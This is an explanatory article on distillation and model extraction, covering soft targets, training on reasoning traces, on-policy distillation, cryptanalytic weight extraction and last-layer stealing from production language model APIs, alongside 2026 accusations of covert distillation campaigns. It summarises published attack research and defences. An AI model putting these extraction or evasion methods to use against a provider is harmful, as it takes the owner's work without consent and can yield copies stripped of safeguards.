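# Can a Neural Network Be Made Hard to Copy? Distillation, Extraction and the Cost of Cloning a Frontier Model

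## What does it mean to copy a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of them. A developer that has paid to train such a model usually earns the money back by charging customers to send it questions over the internet and receive text in return. A customer can also save that text and train another model on it, which is called distillation. The model that supplies the text is the teacher, and the model trained on it is the student. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In 2026 distillation became the subject of a political dispute, after American companies accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models without permission.

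People use the word "copy" for a stolen file of weights, a model that gives the same answers as another, and a model that is merely as good as another at programming. These are very different things to own, so how serious the copying is depends on which one the copier ends up with.

### Tokens, weights and training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. For SmolLM3, a small open model, the list has about 128,000 entries, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Given a stretch of text, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every entry on the list. A formula called softmax then turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to one:

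*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 500-token answer takes 500 runs. Each run produces about 128,000 probabilities, but the reader sees only the chosen token.

Developers set a model's weights in stages. The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole process for its Olmo 3 models. As Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*, it began with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, including crawled sources and academic papers. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and one on another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the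 model to long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has had little practice at doing what a user asks.

The model gets that practice in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on prompts paired with good responses, still predicting token by token. Ettinger and colleagues then used preference tuning, in which each training example pairs a better response with a worse one. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them (for example, by checking a mathematical answer or running the code), and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the supervised fine-tuning examples contained long reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its final answer.

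For this model, post-training was small next to pretraining. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days, 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training. The gap is wider when measured in tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining figure. Frontier laboratories may divide their effort quite differently, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that capability gains increasingly come from what developers do after the initial training. This matters for copying because post-training data closely resemble the responses a model's owner sells. A saved prompt with its response is already a supervised fine-tuning example. Such examples would be a poor substitute for trillions of tokens of pretraining text, but a copier usually has a base model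 already or can download one.

A model's owner has much that customers don't see: the weights, earlier versions from partway through training, the data and the code. Ettinger and colleagues call all of this the "model flow" and released theirs in full. Developers of open-weight models publish the final weights and often little else. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and offer an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's program sends a prompt and receives a response. One prompt and its response make up an exchange.

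### Three things called copying

In the plainest sense, copying a neural network means taking its weights, which are stored as a file. For a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, the file is 64 gigabytes. Anyone who has it can run the model without training anything.

Reproducing a model's behaviour means building a second network that gives the same output for the same input, errors included. The second network's weights need not resemble the original's. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why for a common type of network, whose neurons pass on positive sums and turn negative ones into zero. If a neuron has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4, an input of 1 contributes 12 to the next layer. Doubling the incoming weight to 6 and halving the outgoing weight to 2 leaves the contribution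 at 12, and the same holds for any other input. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the output unchanged. Infinitely many other networks therefore behave identically to the original, and queries cannot distinguish between them. The paper also proves that deciding whether two networks agree on every input is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general, even for someone who holds both sets of weights.

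Acquiring a model's capabilities is easier, since the student only has to do the tasks well and can make different mistakes from the teacher's. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the teacher learned to read photographed house numbers from 73,257 labelled images and got 97.36 per cent of a test right. The student had the same images without the labels, obtained the teacher's answers for only 250 of them, and got 95.82 per cent right. A student trained on those 250 answers alone got 79.25 per cent, so the unlabelled images added 16.57 percentage points. A student language model similarly benefits from its own pretraining, and it can be hard to tell afterwards how much of its ability came from the teacher.

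*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly separates recovering a model's parameters or architecture from copying its capabilities, whether in general or for one chosen skill. The disputes of 2026 are mostly about copying capabilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) defines distillation attacks as covert campaigns to extract one model's capabilities and replicate them in another, which doesn't require breaking into a server.

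### Capability and fidelity

A copy can match the original's ability or its behaviour, and these are measured separately. Capability is how well the copy performs tasks, which for questions with a right answer is the share it gets right. Fidelity is how exactly the copy reproduces the original's outputs, measured as the share of questions on which the two give the same answer, right or wrong. Suppose a weak teacher and two students each answer five multiplication questions.

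| Question | Correct answer | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 12 × 12 | 144 | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| 17 × 6 | 102 | 112 | 112 | 102 |
| 19 × 7 | 133 | 123 | 123 | 133 |
| 23 × 9 | 207 | 217 | 217 | 207 |

Student A matches the teacher on all five questions and gets two right, so its fidelity is 100 per cent and its capability is 40 per cent. Student B has a fidelity of 40 per cent and a capability of 100 per cent. Student B is a much better calculator but, judged by fidelity, barely a copy.

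When two models are both accurate, fidelity cannot fall far below accuracy. If each answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, both must be right, and therefore agree, on at least 80 per cent. A fidelity of 80 per cent is the minimum for such a pair, so it is not a sign of copying, and agreement on wrong answers is better evidence.

Jagielski and colleagues tested how high fidelity could go by giving the copier the teacher's own training images (pictures of clothing) and its exact training method. The students still matched the teacher on only 93.4 per cent of test images, on a task where accuracy was about 90 per cent. Adding the teacher's random starting weights and its order of training data raised the figure to just 93.7 per cent, because graphics processors introduce small variations. Students resembled the teacher much less on inputs unlike their training data. On random noise, students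 with different starting points agreed with the teacher about 60 per cent of the time.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) also found large differences between students and teachers, even when the student had enough capacity to match its teacher perfectly. When the two have the same design, the student tends not to match the teacher, yet does better on new data. With a much stronger teacher, such as a group of networks with combined predictions, higher fidelity did bring higher accuracy. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance. A company that wants a good programming model therefore has little reason to pursue fidelity for its own sake. Fidelity is useful to an attacker who wants to rehearse on a copy because, as Jagielski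 and colleagues point out, an input that fools a faithful copy is more likely to fool the original.

### What the copier can see

At a minimum, a language model's API returns the final text. Anyone with an account can get this text, and LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that this openness makes it hard to treat ordinary outputs as trade secrets. Each exchange gives the student model a prompt and its answer, but not the intermediate reasoning.

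Reasoning traces give the student the intermediate steps that final answers leave out. In a test by Anthropic, reported by 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, against 71.8 per cent for a student trained on summaries of the traces. OpenAI has found the same pattern in coding and defensive security, according to O’Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Both companies restrict access to exact traces and have a commercial interest in justifying the restriction, but the direction of the result is plausible, since a summary drops steps that the student could have practised. The 8.6-point difference measures the value of full traces over summaries, not how much the student gained from Claude overall.

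Some APIs also return probabilities for the most likely tokens at each step. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives 20 tokens as the usual maximum. After "The capital of Australia is", the text might show only "Canberra", while the probabilities might be 0.90 for Canberra, 0.07 for Sydney and 0.01 for Melbourne. The student then also learns which wrong answers were likely and how likely each was. An owner can offer probabilities without traces, or traces without probabilities, because a trace adds tokens to an exchange while probabilities add information about each token.

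Full logits cover the whole vocabulary, so a 500-token answer from a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 comes with 64 million numbers, compared with 10,000 for the top 20 probabilities at each token. The extra numbers probably help less than that difference suggests. Jagielski and colleagues used a teacher trained on a billion Instagram images to label about 130,000 images for a student, with a probability for each of 1,000 classes. The student had the right class among its top five guesses 84.81 per cent of the time when trained on all 1,000 probabilities, 85.00 per cent with only the five highest, and 83.50 per cent with the dataset's ordinary labels and no teacher. The highest few probabilities provided practically all of the benefit, though this may not fully hold for a language model, whose vocabulary is more than a hundred times larger. Jagielski and colleagues were also able to use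 raw logits, at high numerical precision, to recover the weights of a small two-layer network.

A copier who has the weights gets all of this and also controls the network. They can compute any logit, inspect the network's internal workings, train it further and remove its safeguards, and the owner cannot cut off their access by closing an account. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns developers who plan to publish weights that they cannot revise design and training decisions after release and will have trouble tracing the versions that spread. It also advises them to estimate beforehand how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, a difference that increases with model size.

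### Permission

The technique is much older than the dispute about it. In 2006 Cristian Bucilă and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a large collection of models, to save memory and computing time, and in 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised the method as distillation. Research on model theft developed alongside. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) traces it from 2016 work by Florian Tramèr and colleagues to attacks on language models from 2020 onwards. The 2016 work was one of the early demonstrations that prediction services leak enough information to train a substitute.

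Companies that complain of distillation still consider the method legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese laboratories of mass extraction from Claude, calls it "widely used and legitimate" and notes that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models for customers. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) quotes a joint advisory by three US security agencies that also calls distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" but objects to how Chinese companies use it.

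The training computation is the same whether or not the teacher's owner has agreed. Objections to unauthorised distillation concern the lack of consent and how the copier got access. Just Security, a law and policy journal, emphasises access through fraudulent accounts, infrastructure for evading detection and the deliberate circumvention of defences. But a researcher who trains a small student on a few thousand answers from one ordinary paid account may break the provider's terms without deceiving anybody about who is asking. That is also unauthorised distillation, but the national security arguments concern much larger and more covert copying.

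Permission also affects what the distiller can use. An owner distilling its own model has the weights and can train the student on every logit. An outsider normally has only the output text, perhaps a few probabilities for each token, and whatever reasoning the provider reveals.

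## How does one model learn from another's outputs?

As in any training, the student's weights change to reduce the loss, a measure of how far its prediction is from a target. In the original form of distillation, the target is the teacher's complete set of probabilities. An API customer usually gets only text, and in the summer of 2026 researchers and programmers argued over whether training on text counts as distillation.

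### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted small networks that could replace cumbersome models, such as ten separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. They noticed that the probabilities a good classifier assigns to wrong answers are informative. Given a picture of a BMW, it assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that probability is still many times larger than the one for "carrot". The ordinary label, "BMW", doesn't include this information. They call the label a hard target and the probabilities from the large model, or teacher, soft targets.

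A confident teacher gives wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every logit by a number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

With *T* = 1 this is the usual formula. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities but keeps their order. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and uses a temperature of 1 after training.

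Suppose a teacher model has a vocabulary of three tokens and is given the prompt "She put the milk back in the". Its logits are 6 for "fridge", 2 for "cupboard" and −2 for "piano". Student A has the same logits, while student B has the logits for "cupboard" and "piano" swapped.

| Token | Hard label | Teacher, *T* = 1 | Teacher, *T* = 4 | Student A, *T* = 4 | Student B, *T* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
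| fridge | 1 | 0.9817 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| cupboard | 0 | 0.0180 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| piano | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

With "fridge" as a hard label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for "fridge" at temperature 1. That is −ln 0.9817, or 0.018, for both students, so the label cannot separate the student that puts milk in cupboards from the one that puts it in pianos. Soft targets can. The usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

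KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p* is the teacher's set and *q* is the student's. Student A's divergence is zero. Student B's is 0.155 at temperature 4, and would be 0.071 at temperature 1. Hinton and colleagues use cross-entropy, which exceeds the divergence by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so reducing one reduces the other.

When the correct labels are available, the student can train on both kinds of target at once:

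loss = (1 − *α*) × hard loss + *α* × *T*² × soft loss

The number *α* sets the balance between the soft and hard losses, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the hard loss. The factor *T*² compensates for higher temperatures, which shrink the corrections from soft targets by about that much. At very high temperatures, training amounts to matching the student's logits to the teacher's. Moderate temperatures of 2.5 to 4 worked better for a very small student. The most negative logits have little effect on training at those temperatures, which suggests that a small student can do without them.

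Soft targets can convey a lot of information. Hinton and colleagues trained a speech recognition network on 3 per cent of their data. With hard labels, it classified 44.5 per cent of short slices of audio correctly. With soft targets from a model trained on all the data, it reached 57.0 per cent, close to the 58.9 per cent of a network trained on the full set with hard labels. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the handwritten digits used to train a student. After they adjusted one number in the student to correct for this omission, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

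### Training on sampled text

A language model produces a sequence of tokens, and the next advance came from asking what a student should match in a whole sequence. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked on machine translation. One option was to go through a human translation and apply soft targets at every word. The other was to match the teacher's probabilities for complete translations:

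loss = −Σ*ₜ* *q*(*t* | *s*) log *p*(*t* | *s*)

Here *s* is the source sentence, *t* runs through every possible translation, *q* is the teacher's probability and *p* is the student's. Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible translations grows exponentially with their length. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single translation *ŷ*, the most probable one they could find by beam search, which extends several promising partial sentences at once. The loss then becomes −log *p*(*ŷ* | *s*). This is ordinary next-token training on text the teacher generated, and it uses none of the teacher's probabilities.

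Training on the teacher's text worked better than one would expect. Kim and Rush scored translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Their larger English–German student, taking the most probable word at each step, scored 14.7 without distillation, 15.4 with word-by-word soft targets and 18.9 with the teacher's text. With beam search, the gap narrowed to 17.7 for soft targets and 19.0 for the teacher's text, and for Thai–English soft targets were slightly ahead, 13.6 to 13.4.

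Kim and Rush's explanation is that a small network wastes capacity representing every acceptable translation, and that training on the teacher's top translation focuses that capacity. The English–German student placed an average of 16.9 per cent of its probability on one translation, up from 0.9 per cent. It translated better, even though it became much worse at predicting human translations word by word.

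Training on text is mathematically related to training on soft targets. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) points out that Kim and Rush's method is the limit of using soft targets over whole sentences, as the temperature approaches zero and all the probability gathers on the most likely sentence.

An API normally returns a random sample instead of the most likely text. Training on samples also works in principle because, as Kim and Rush point out in a footnote, the impossible sum equals the average of −log *p*(*t* | *s*) over translations drawn at random from the teacher. Given enough samples, a student trained on plain text is pulled towards the same probabilities as one trained on the full distribution. It may need a lot of them. The teacher in the milk example writes "cupboard" about once in 56 samples and "piano" about once in 3,000,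 whereas a single set of its logits gives both probabilities exactly. In practice, a copier would ask 3,000 different questions instead of repeating one, and the student would learn from what similar contexts have in common.

A copier can also learn more from a teacher's text by sampling several answers to each problem and grading them. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (Padarha, 2025) used eight answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. A simple program scored each answer for correctness, length and format, and compared the score with the average of the eight. Training gave the better answers more weight, and an extra term in the loss made the wrong ones less probable. The 1.5-billion-parameter student did much better on school mathematics than one trained only on the teacher's best answers, but worse on a broad test of knowledge.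 The method uses no logits from the teacher, but the scores help only where a program can check the answer.

### Training on reasoning traces

Training on a reasoning trace uses the same loss on a longer text. If a student's training example is "17 × 6 = 102", it has to learn to produce the answer directly. With "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102", each step is easy to predict from the text before it, and the same steps recur in other problems. When the student later writes out its own steps, it also does more computation before giving an answer. A trace has more tokens, and they spell out a procedure, but each token gives no more information than a token of any other text.

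Traces are particularly useful before reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes text from frontier models as an efficient way to "cold-start" reasoning, while arguing that such text is far from the main driver of Chinese laboratories' progress. In a common version of reinforcement learning, training favours the attempts at a problem that score above their average. If all the attempts fail, they score the same and the student learns nothing from them. A student that solves a kind of problem once in 1,000 tries has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If training on traces raises its success rate to one in five, that chance rises to 83 per cent.

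Once reinforcement learning begins, the student has to write its own attempts. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, makes this point in a February 2026 Interconnects newsletter post, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Generating these attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, and another model's text cannot replace them. A copier can get a good starting point from a teacher's outputs, but still has to supply the computing power for this stage.

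### On-policy distillation

A student trained only on its teacher's text always practises from positions that the teacher reached. In use it continues its own text, and after its first mistake it may be somewhere its training never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write and the teacher score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give the usual loss for a response *o* to a question *q*:

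loss = (1 / |*o*|) Σ*ₜ* KL( student(· | *q*, *o*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ teacher(· | *q*, *o*₍<ₜ₎) )

Here |*o*| is the number of tokens in the response, and *o*₍<ₜ₎ is everything the student has written before token *t*. The student writes a response, and the teacher processes that text without adding to it, which gives the teacher's probabilities at every position. The loss is the average divergence over the response, and training reduces it over many responses.

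Suppose the student is multiplying 17 by 6 and has correctly written "60 +". It gives "48" a probability of 0.6 and "42" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence at this token is 0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.95), or about 1.14. It is close to zero at the earlier tokens, where the two models agree, so training mainly corrects the step that went wrong. Reinforcement learning would normally give the whole response a single score for being wrong, which would make the correct "60" less likely along with the "48".

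The teacher came first in the milk example, but here the student comes first, so the formula heavily penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher gives a low probability, and much less for leaving out some of the teacher's alternatives. Lu (2025) uses the same order in *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the company Thinking Machines Lab, and argues that a signal at every token makes training much more efficient.

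Wang and colleagues found that the gains from on-policy distillation come quickly and then stall. If the two models are very similar, the student gains little from the teacher. If they come from different families, the teacher's scores on the student's unfamiliar text become noisy, and performance can decline. Their method keeps the reward from reinforcement learning and uses the teacher only to divide it among tokens. Within a successful response, a token gets a larger share if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. Across ten mathematics tests, a student with 4 billion parameters trained this way scored on average about three points higher than with on-policy distillation.

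Both methods need the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher didn't write. Chat APIs that return probabilities generally do so only for the model's own output, so on-policy distillation in this form usually requires the teacher's weights. Padarha adds that distillation from logits needs a student of the same family with the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If the teacher has "refrigerator" as one token and the student splits it into three, their probabilities can't be matched token by token. Researchers have found ways to compare different vocabularies, but training on the teacher's text avoids the problem, since any student can split that text with its own tokenizer.

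### The teacher as grader, task writer and cleaner

A teacher can also help without supplying text for the student to reproduce. Lambert's *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026) lists providing preference data and checking answers for reinforcement learning among the ordinary uses of a stronger model in post-training. LawAI likewise says that distillation, as the term is now used, includes using models as judges.

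A copier can use the teacher as a grader by sending it the student's answer and a rubric, or list of criteria, and asking for a score. The score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the teacher a reward model. The copier can also send two answers, ask which is better, and use the result as an example for preference tuning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude for rubric-based grading. Interconnects doubts that these grades fed directly into a training run, because DeepSeek had spread its access so widely.

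Graders are most useful for work that a program cannot check, such as essays and advice. For programming, the teacher can write tasks instead. It might describe a small program and supply tests for it. The student then attempts the task, and a computer runs the tests. The teacher does not need to solve the task itself, and the copier can reuse it for any number of attempts.

Lambert considers most distillation fairly benign, with developers using many tokens of a model's output to clean and refine data they already have. One of his examples is olmOCR, a specialised model that converts PDF files into clean text. A developer might use a GPT model to make the first training examples for such a converter, run the converter over a huge collection of documents, and train a new language model from scratch on the result. Lambert asks whether the new language model is distilled from GPT. Its training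 text came from the documents' writers, and GPT helped extract it from the files.

In imitation, narrowly defined, the target is the teacher's output, and the loss is lowest when the student reproduces it. A student that trains on the teacher's grades has no such target, so it can arrive at a solution the teacher would never have written. It can even outperform the teacher where judging an answer is easier than producing one. The student can still pick up the teacher's biases. If the teacher overrates long answers, the student will learn to write long answers. But the teacher's influence is on the student's ability and preferences, so anyone who later compares the two models' outputs may find little resemblance in wording.

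The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Who writes the text | Signal | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft targets | A dataset or the teacher | Probabilities across the vocabulary at every token | Logits, or at least the top few probabilities |
| Sampled text | The teacher | One chosen token at each position | An ordinary account |
| Reasoning traces | The teacher | One chosen token at each position, in a much longer text | A model that reveals its trace |
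| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probabilities at every token of the student's text | Usually the weights |
| Grading | The student | One score or choice per answer | An ordinary account |

A customer with only an ordinary account can sample text from the teacher model and have it grade the student's answers. Grades give the least information per answer, but unlike text written by the teacher, they apply to the student's own mistakes.

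### Is it distillation without the logits?

In June and July 2026, several programmers and researchers disagreed publicly about distillation through an API. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, said it was impossible. Stanislav Fort, an AI researcher, called it very inefficient without logits. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Lambert replied that, for language models, "distillation" now means training on sampled text.

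Sanfilippo is right if distillation means matching the teacher's full distribution. Lambert had conceded this in February, when he wrote in Interconnects that the technical form is "not actually possible from API models", because they do not expose the necessary information, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name for current practice. But "impossible" is too strong, because some APIs return the top few probabilities, which are partial soft targets. Researchers have also not limited the term to training on logits. Kim and Rush called training on a teacher's text knowledge distillation in 2016, long before the dispute over Chinese laboratories. If Sanfilippo means that one model cannot acquire another's abilities through an API, he is wrong.

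Fort's claim is surely correct per token. The missing information matters more when the teacher is less certain of the next word. If it gives "fridge" a probability of 98 per cent, the word alone conveys nearly everything, but if three continuations are equally likely, one sample leaves out most of the information. The speech experiment by Hinton and colleagues shows that soft targets can help a great deal when data are scarce, but it compared them with ordinary labels for single slices of audio, not with text written by a teacher. Kim and Rush did compare soft targets with a teacher's text, and the text produced better results for English–German. This shows that more information per token need not produce a better student. However, their models were tiny by current standards and they chose the text by beam search, so the result does not show that logits are useless to a modern student.

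Counting information per token also ignores how much storage logits need. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and two bytes per number, the full set of logits for a million answers of 500 tokens each would fill about 128 terabytes, while the text would take a few gigabytes. The greater efficiency of logits is also irrelevant to a copier who cannot buy them at any price. For that copier, the useful comparison is between the model's text answers and other sources of training data, such as text written by hired people or generated by a weaker model.

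Greenblatt and Lambert are right about usage. Interconnects gives the colloquial definition of distillation as using a stronger model's outputs to train a smaller one, and LawAI describes a similar widening of the term. But their point does not answer Fort's objection, which was about efficiency. Under the wide definition, knowing that a company "distilled" a rival's model also reveals very little about how much it gained, because the term covers both a student trained on millions of traces and a model whose developer once used GPT to help clean some PDFs. By this standard Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, as Lambert notes, and Olmo from a mixture of open and closed ones.

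Sanfilippo's distinction does matter when the teacher's weights are public. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* suggests that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify and experiment with them. Anyone who downloads the weights can compute every logit and have the teacher score a student's own text, so they can use all the methods in the table. If an open-weight teacher is strong enough, this access could outweigh a closed model's advantage in ability.

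## Can a copier obtain the weights themselves?

To get the weights of a closed model, a copier must either calculate them from the model's answers or steal the file. Calculation works perfectly on very simple models and, with difficulty, on small neural networks, but on commercial language models it has recovered only one layer.

### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression turns several input numbers into one probability, such as the chance that an email is spam. It multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability *p*. Undoing the conversion leaves an ordinary linear equation:

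ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

The copier chooses the inputs and the API returns *p*, so the only unknowns are the *n* weights and the constant. Each query gives one equation, so *n* + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all the unknowns, or three queries for a model with two inputs.

| Inputs chosen | Probability returned | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
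| 0, 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0.9241 | 2.5 | *w*₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | *w*₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this on Amazon's prediction service, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied one model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price for such queries at the time, 50 cents per thousand, either copy would have cost less than a dollar. Returning only a label, without probabilities, made extraction harder but did not prevent it, though for some kinds of model the attack needed up to 100 times as many queries.

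### Small neural networks

In a ReLU network, whose neurons turn negative sums into zero, the output is a linear function of the input until a neuron switches on or off, which changes the slope. If the neuron has incoming weights of 3 and 6 and an outgoing weight of 4, the slope changes by 12 along the first input and 24 along the second, so the copier learns that the second incoming weight is twice the first. The weights' absolute size doesn't matter, because rescaling a neuron leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Their sign does matter, but the copier can't determine it from the change in slope alone.

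Jagielski and colleagues used such changes in slope for the first practical extraction of a two-layer network. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the attack to deeper networks. Once they knew the first layer, they could compute its output themselves and repeat the attack on the next. They extracted a network of about 100,000 parameters, trained to read handwritten digits, in under an hour with about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003.

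This method scales badly because it generally has to find the neurons' signs by trying every combination in a layer. Ten neurons have 1,024 combinations, and 256 neurons have about 10⁷⁷. Errors also grow with depth. An error of one part in a million in the first layer can become one part in ten thousand in the second, which may be enough to make the third unrecoverable. Carlini and colleagues found ways to improve the precision, but the copier still cannot set the inputs of a deep layer directly, and for any given input about half the neurons are off, so their weights don't affect the output.

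*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced the exhaustive search for signs with a faster method. On a 256-core computer, it took about half an hour to find the signs for a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million parameters. The experiment started from the correct sizes of the weights, as *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out. In practice, nobody had efficiently recovered both sizes and signs beyond the third layer. Liu and colleagues then extracted almost all the weights of eight-layer networks, though with only eight neurons per layer. When an API returns only labels, the best result is also for small networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) copied image classifiers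 with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98 per cent of random inputs.

Some networks provably take too many queries to copy. Jagielski and colleagues construct a two-layer network whose output is zero except on a tiny fraction of inputs. A copier can find those inputs only by trial and error, which takes on the order of 10²⁴ queries for a network with 8-bit inputs and 30 neurons. This is a poor way to protect a product, because a customer would be just as unlikely as a copier to encounter the hidden behaviour.

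Language models are much harder to copy this way than these small classifiers. A copier can enter only whole tokens, so they cannot change an input by a millionth to look for a change in slope. Language models also use smoother functions than ReLU, contain attention layers that the attacks don't handle, calculate at lower precision and are vastly larger. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, removed one of these obstacles. They recovered feed-forward blocks, which language models repeat in every layer, from Qwen and Gemma models closely enough to predict the blocks' outputs with a typical error below 1 per cent. However, they fed numbers directly into a block and read its output at high precision. A customer can do neither, and Shi and Fu write that deriving a block's responses from the model's final output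 "remains unsolved".

### The last layer of a language model

In 2024, two groups independently found that the last layer is an exception. Just before choosing a token, a language model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's hidden width, usually a few thousand. The last layer multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix of weights *W* to produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

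*z* = *Wh*

Suppose the model in the milk example has a hidden width of two, and its last layer computes

- fridge = *h*₁
- cupboard = *h*₂
- piano = 2*h*₂ − *h*₁

A hidden state of (6, 2) gives the logits 6, 2 and −2. For every prompt, the logit for "piano" is twice the logit for "cupboard" minus the logit for "fridge". The three logits therefore vary in only two independent ways, so all the model's outputs lie on a plane. A copier who collects logits from several prompts can detect this and infer that the hidden width is two.

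The same holds for 100,000 logits and a width of 2,048. The first 2,048 sets of logits are generally independent of each other, and every later set is a combination of them. A standard technique called singular value decomposition gives the number of independent sets and also the last layer's weights, up to a transformation. The transformation remains unknown because a model that computed *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₁ − *h*₂ instead of *h*₁ and *h*₂, with its last layer adjusted to match, would produce the same outputs.

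In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this to OpenAI's models with the company's permission. The API returned probabilities for only the top few tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose, and this was enough to reconstruct the full logits. Extracting the whole last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, cost under $20. Finding the width of a version of GPT-3.5 cost about $200, and they estimated that extracting its entire last layer would have cost about $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the width but asked them not to publish it. The other group's paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), put the width of GPT-3.5 at about 4,096.

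The last layer is a small part of a model. In Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, it has 131 million weights, just under 2 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to another layer. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that much of the next layer may be impossible to recover. In a toy model, 87.5 per cent of the weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output, because no input ever exercised them. That would prevent an exact copy, but a copier could give those weights any values and the copy would work just as well.

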